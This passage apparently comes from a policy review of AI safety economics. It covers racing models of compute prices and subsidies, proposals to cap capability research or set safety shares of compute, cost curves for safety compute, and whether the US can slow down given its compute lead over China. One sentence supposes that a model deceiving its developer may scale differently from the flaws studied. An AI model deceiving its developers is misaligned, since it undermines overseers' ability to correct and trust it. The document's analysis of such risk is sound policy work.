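The odds of safety are the chance of no disaster divided by the chance of a disaster. B and A are productivity factors, α and β measure the returns to extra compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and everyone suffers a loss if there is one. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model by algebra, so they searched numerically for outcomes in which no developer would gain by changing its plan. They checked their claims at many combinations of inputs, which is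 strong evidence about the model but not a proof.

When developers are identical, a higher compute price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of safety are 9 to 1, and a price rise makes every developer halve both kinds of compute. If θ is 2, the odds improve by a factor of 1.41 and the chance of a safe outcome rises from 90% to 92.7%, because each developer does less safety work but its weaker system also needs less. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 88.3%.

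Higher compute prices make AI safer if safety compute must grow proportionally faster than performance compute to keep risk constant. Canale's experiments, described earlier, suggest that it grows more slowly. The effort needed to fix the flaws studied rose with model size to the power of 0.60 or less, while training compute rises at least in proportion to size. On that evidence, a tax on chips could make AI less safe. But the experiments were simple tests of particular flaws, and problems such as a model deceiving its developer may scale differently.

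A government could also lower the price for one developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals fall so far behind that the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes the developer wants only to win. If it also values having powerful AI sooner, it may keep racing even without close rivals. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk of disaster by intensifying the race.

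When θ is fairly high, subsidising the developer that is better at turning compute into performance tends to be better than subsidising its rival, because a bigger lead reduces the competitive pressure on the leader. In the examples, where the subsidised developer pays half price, having no subsidy is best when θ is very high.

Developers may also disagree about how hard safety is. Suppose two developers have the same true productivity, A = 10, but one believes that its A is much higher. It thinks a little safety work is enough, so it puts most of any subsidy into performance. Its more cautious rival believes that safety is expensive and buys more safety compute. Subsidizing the cautious developer makes it more likely to win. Jensen and colleagues find that this is the better choice whenever the gap in beliefs is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the gap is small,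 it may be safer to subsidize the optimistic developer. The result does not hold when the developers' risks are independent.

Which developer to subsidize also depends on why a developer is cautious. If it is cautious because it thinks a disaster would do more damage, subsidizing its less worried rival often does more good. This is because the cautious developer doesn't cut safety much when it falls behind, while the rival races less hard once it has a lead. A government would therefore need to know the reason for a developer's caution, and developers could exaggerate their safety costs to qualify. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer cheap compute in return for a promised level of safety, which would make the developer's stated beliefs less important.

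### Shares and caps on compute

Several proposals would set how developers divide their compute or budgets. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project has since published more detailed plans. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes four options and weaknesses in each.

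| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to serving customers | Only a stopgap |
| Minimum shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must recognise when a model is helping with AI research |
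| Risk ceiling | No more than 1% existential risk per company per month | Relies on assessors' judgement, which companies or governments could influence |

The minimum shares leave 5% of compute for capability research. Companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay for the work and share the benefits with its competitors. Lifland and colleagues would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked. In November, Dean and Larsen proposed capping capability research at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year, and think that a year would probably be too little without a more durable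 policy to follow it.

Setting the same share for every company does not equalise their marginal costs. Under the 70% rule, a company with enough customers to fill 70% of its chips loses research time but earns extra revenue. One with customers for only 40% would have to cut its prices or leave chips idle. Cost curves could show how much their marginal costs differ, and whether a lower share for some companies would achieve the same delay at less cost.

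The risk ceiling avoids this problem because each company can choose its own way to stay below it. But Redwood Research's objection applies most directly to this ceiling. If three companies each took the full 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 30% after one year and 40% after 17 months. A government that took the 30% risk seriously would be unlikely to accept it. By comparison, Lifland and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

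IFP, a US think tank, prefers a conditional rule. A government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. It would wait until a company crossed a threshold before pushing it to move resources into deploying AI, making automated research safer or strengthening society's defences. This avoids slowing down too early, but it depends on noticing in time that a threshold has been crossed. Lifland and colleagues also worry that a government that plans to wait may change its mind or find that more dangerous milestones have already passed.

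### Should customers or researchers give up the chips?

More compute for safety research means less for capability research or customers. In the model from the previous section, Gan starts with a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. This developer takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Danger builds up each month that a model is in use and each time a stronger one arrives. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion.

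Whether it is cheaper to take chips from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers' service would improve once development ends and capability researchers no longer need their chips. Gan finds that taking chips from customers is cheaper if customers would get more than 63.5% of the compute once development ends, and that otherwise capability research should give up some too. If all the freed chips can serve customers, their share rises to 95%, so delaying the end of development is expensive and the chips should come from customers. If the freed chips are in data centres unsuited to serving customers, the customers' share stays at 45% and capability research is the cheaper source.

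The starting split of compute also affects who should give up chips first. If capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, it should go first, whatever happens to the chips afterwards. Gan calculates from Anthropic's share-sale filing that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so it suggests, but doesn't establish, that Anthropic's researchers should give up chips first.

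In Gan's best-known result, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Safety research starts with more than a third of the compute and drops to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Starting early helps because the knowledge gained provides protection throughout the rest of development. Giving safety research a constant 14.8% of compute deprives customers of the same amount of services but reduces the probability only to 58%.

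Both the 75% and the effectiveness of safety research are assumptions. Lifland and colleagues offered 75% as an example, along with a guess that good regulation could reduce it to 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a one-year pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The model adds the proportional effect, which is to cut the accumulated danger roughly in half. The same policy reduces a starting probability of 25% to 14%, and one of 10% to about 5%.

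Gan's results for larger sacrifices form a rough cost curve for safety compute. The table assumes all freed chips can serve customers. The cost per point is the extra service lost for each further percentage point of risk removed, measured as a percentage of services during the 18 months.

| Services lost | Risk if only customers pay | Cost per point | Risk if research may pay too | Cost per point |
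|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | – | 75.0% | – |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 0.5 | 51.0% | 0.5 |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 1.5 | 33.9% | 1.3 |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 5.8 | 21.1% | 2.7 |

The marginal cost rises about twelvefold if the chips for safety work are taken only from customers, but less than sixfold if some can also be taken from capability research. A government planning a small increase in safety compute could leave capability research alone, but one that wanted to cut the risk by more than half would save a lot by slowing that research.

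The companion paper on risk ceilings examines whether a government could guarantee both a limit on monthly risk and a maximum delay of a year. By the end of development, the risk without protection would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research would have to halve that risk almost six times. This would take 17.2 of the 30 available months if every chip were used for safety research and the research were as productive as assumed. If it were only half as productive, no policy could meet both limits.

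One policy is to do safety research first and then follow the normal development path. Compute quadruples in a year in the model, so a developer that starts a year late can match its original research pace with 12.5% of its chips instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety. In one version of the model, the probability of catastrophe is 8% even at the lowest productivity for which the policy works. Customers lose all of their services for the first two years, which amounts to a 13% loss over five years. The model leaves out revenue, and a company that served nobody for two years would struggle to pay for its chips.

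### Can the United States afford to slow down?

All these limits could reduce the United States' lead over China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can accept this because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of compute capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about 6 to 1.

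Parrack estimates that a leading US developer has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The US developer could therefore match the Chinese developer's pace with 29% of its own compute if the Chinese developer used all its compute for research, or 14% if it used half. In the second case, Dean and Larsen's 15% cap would keep the two at about the same pace, and the United States could use the remaining chips for safety, security and customers.

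Slowing down may also delay developers less than it seems to. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. Extra time would also help US companies protect their models, since a lead is worth little if China can steal the models behind it. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead at 4–8 months but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US developers stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying US models and methods.

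Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute while US companies can't, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident. If four US companies split nine units of compute equally and China pooled its single unit, each US company would still have more than twice as much as its rival. A failure of export controls would do more damage. If a US developer's advantage fell from 3.5 times to 1.5 times, it would need 67% of its chips, instead of 29%, to match a rival that used all its compute for research, and the 15% cap would leave it far behind.

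The future of those controls is uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes US policy as undecided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies and would benefit from stricter controls, has published a scenario in which those companies catch up by 2028 because the United States leaves loopholes. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* argues that any slowdown needs matching Chinese restraint. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. If Salib is right, the compute advantage that makes a US slowdown feasible could also make it harder for China to agree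 to one.
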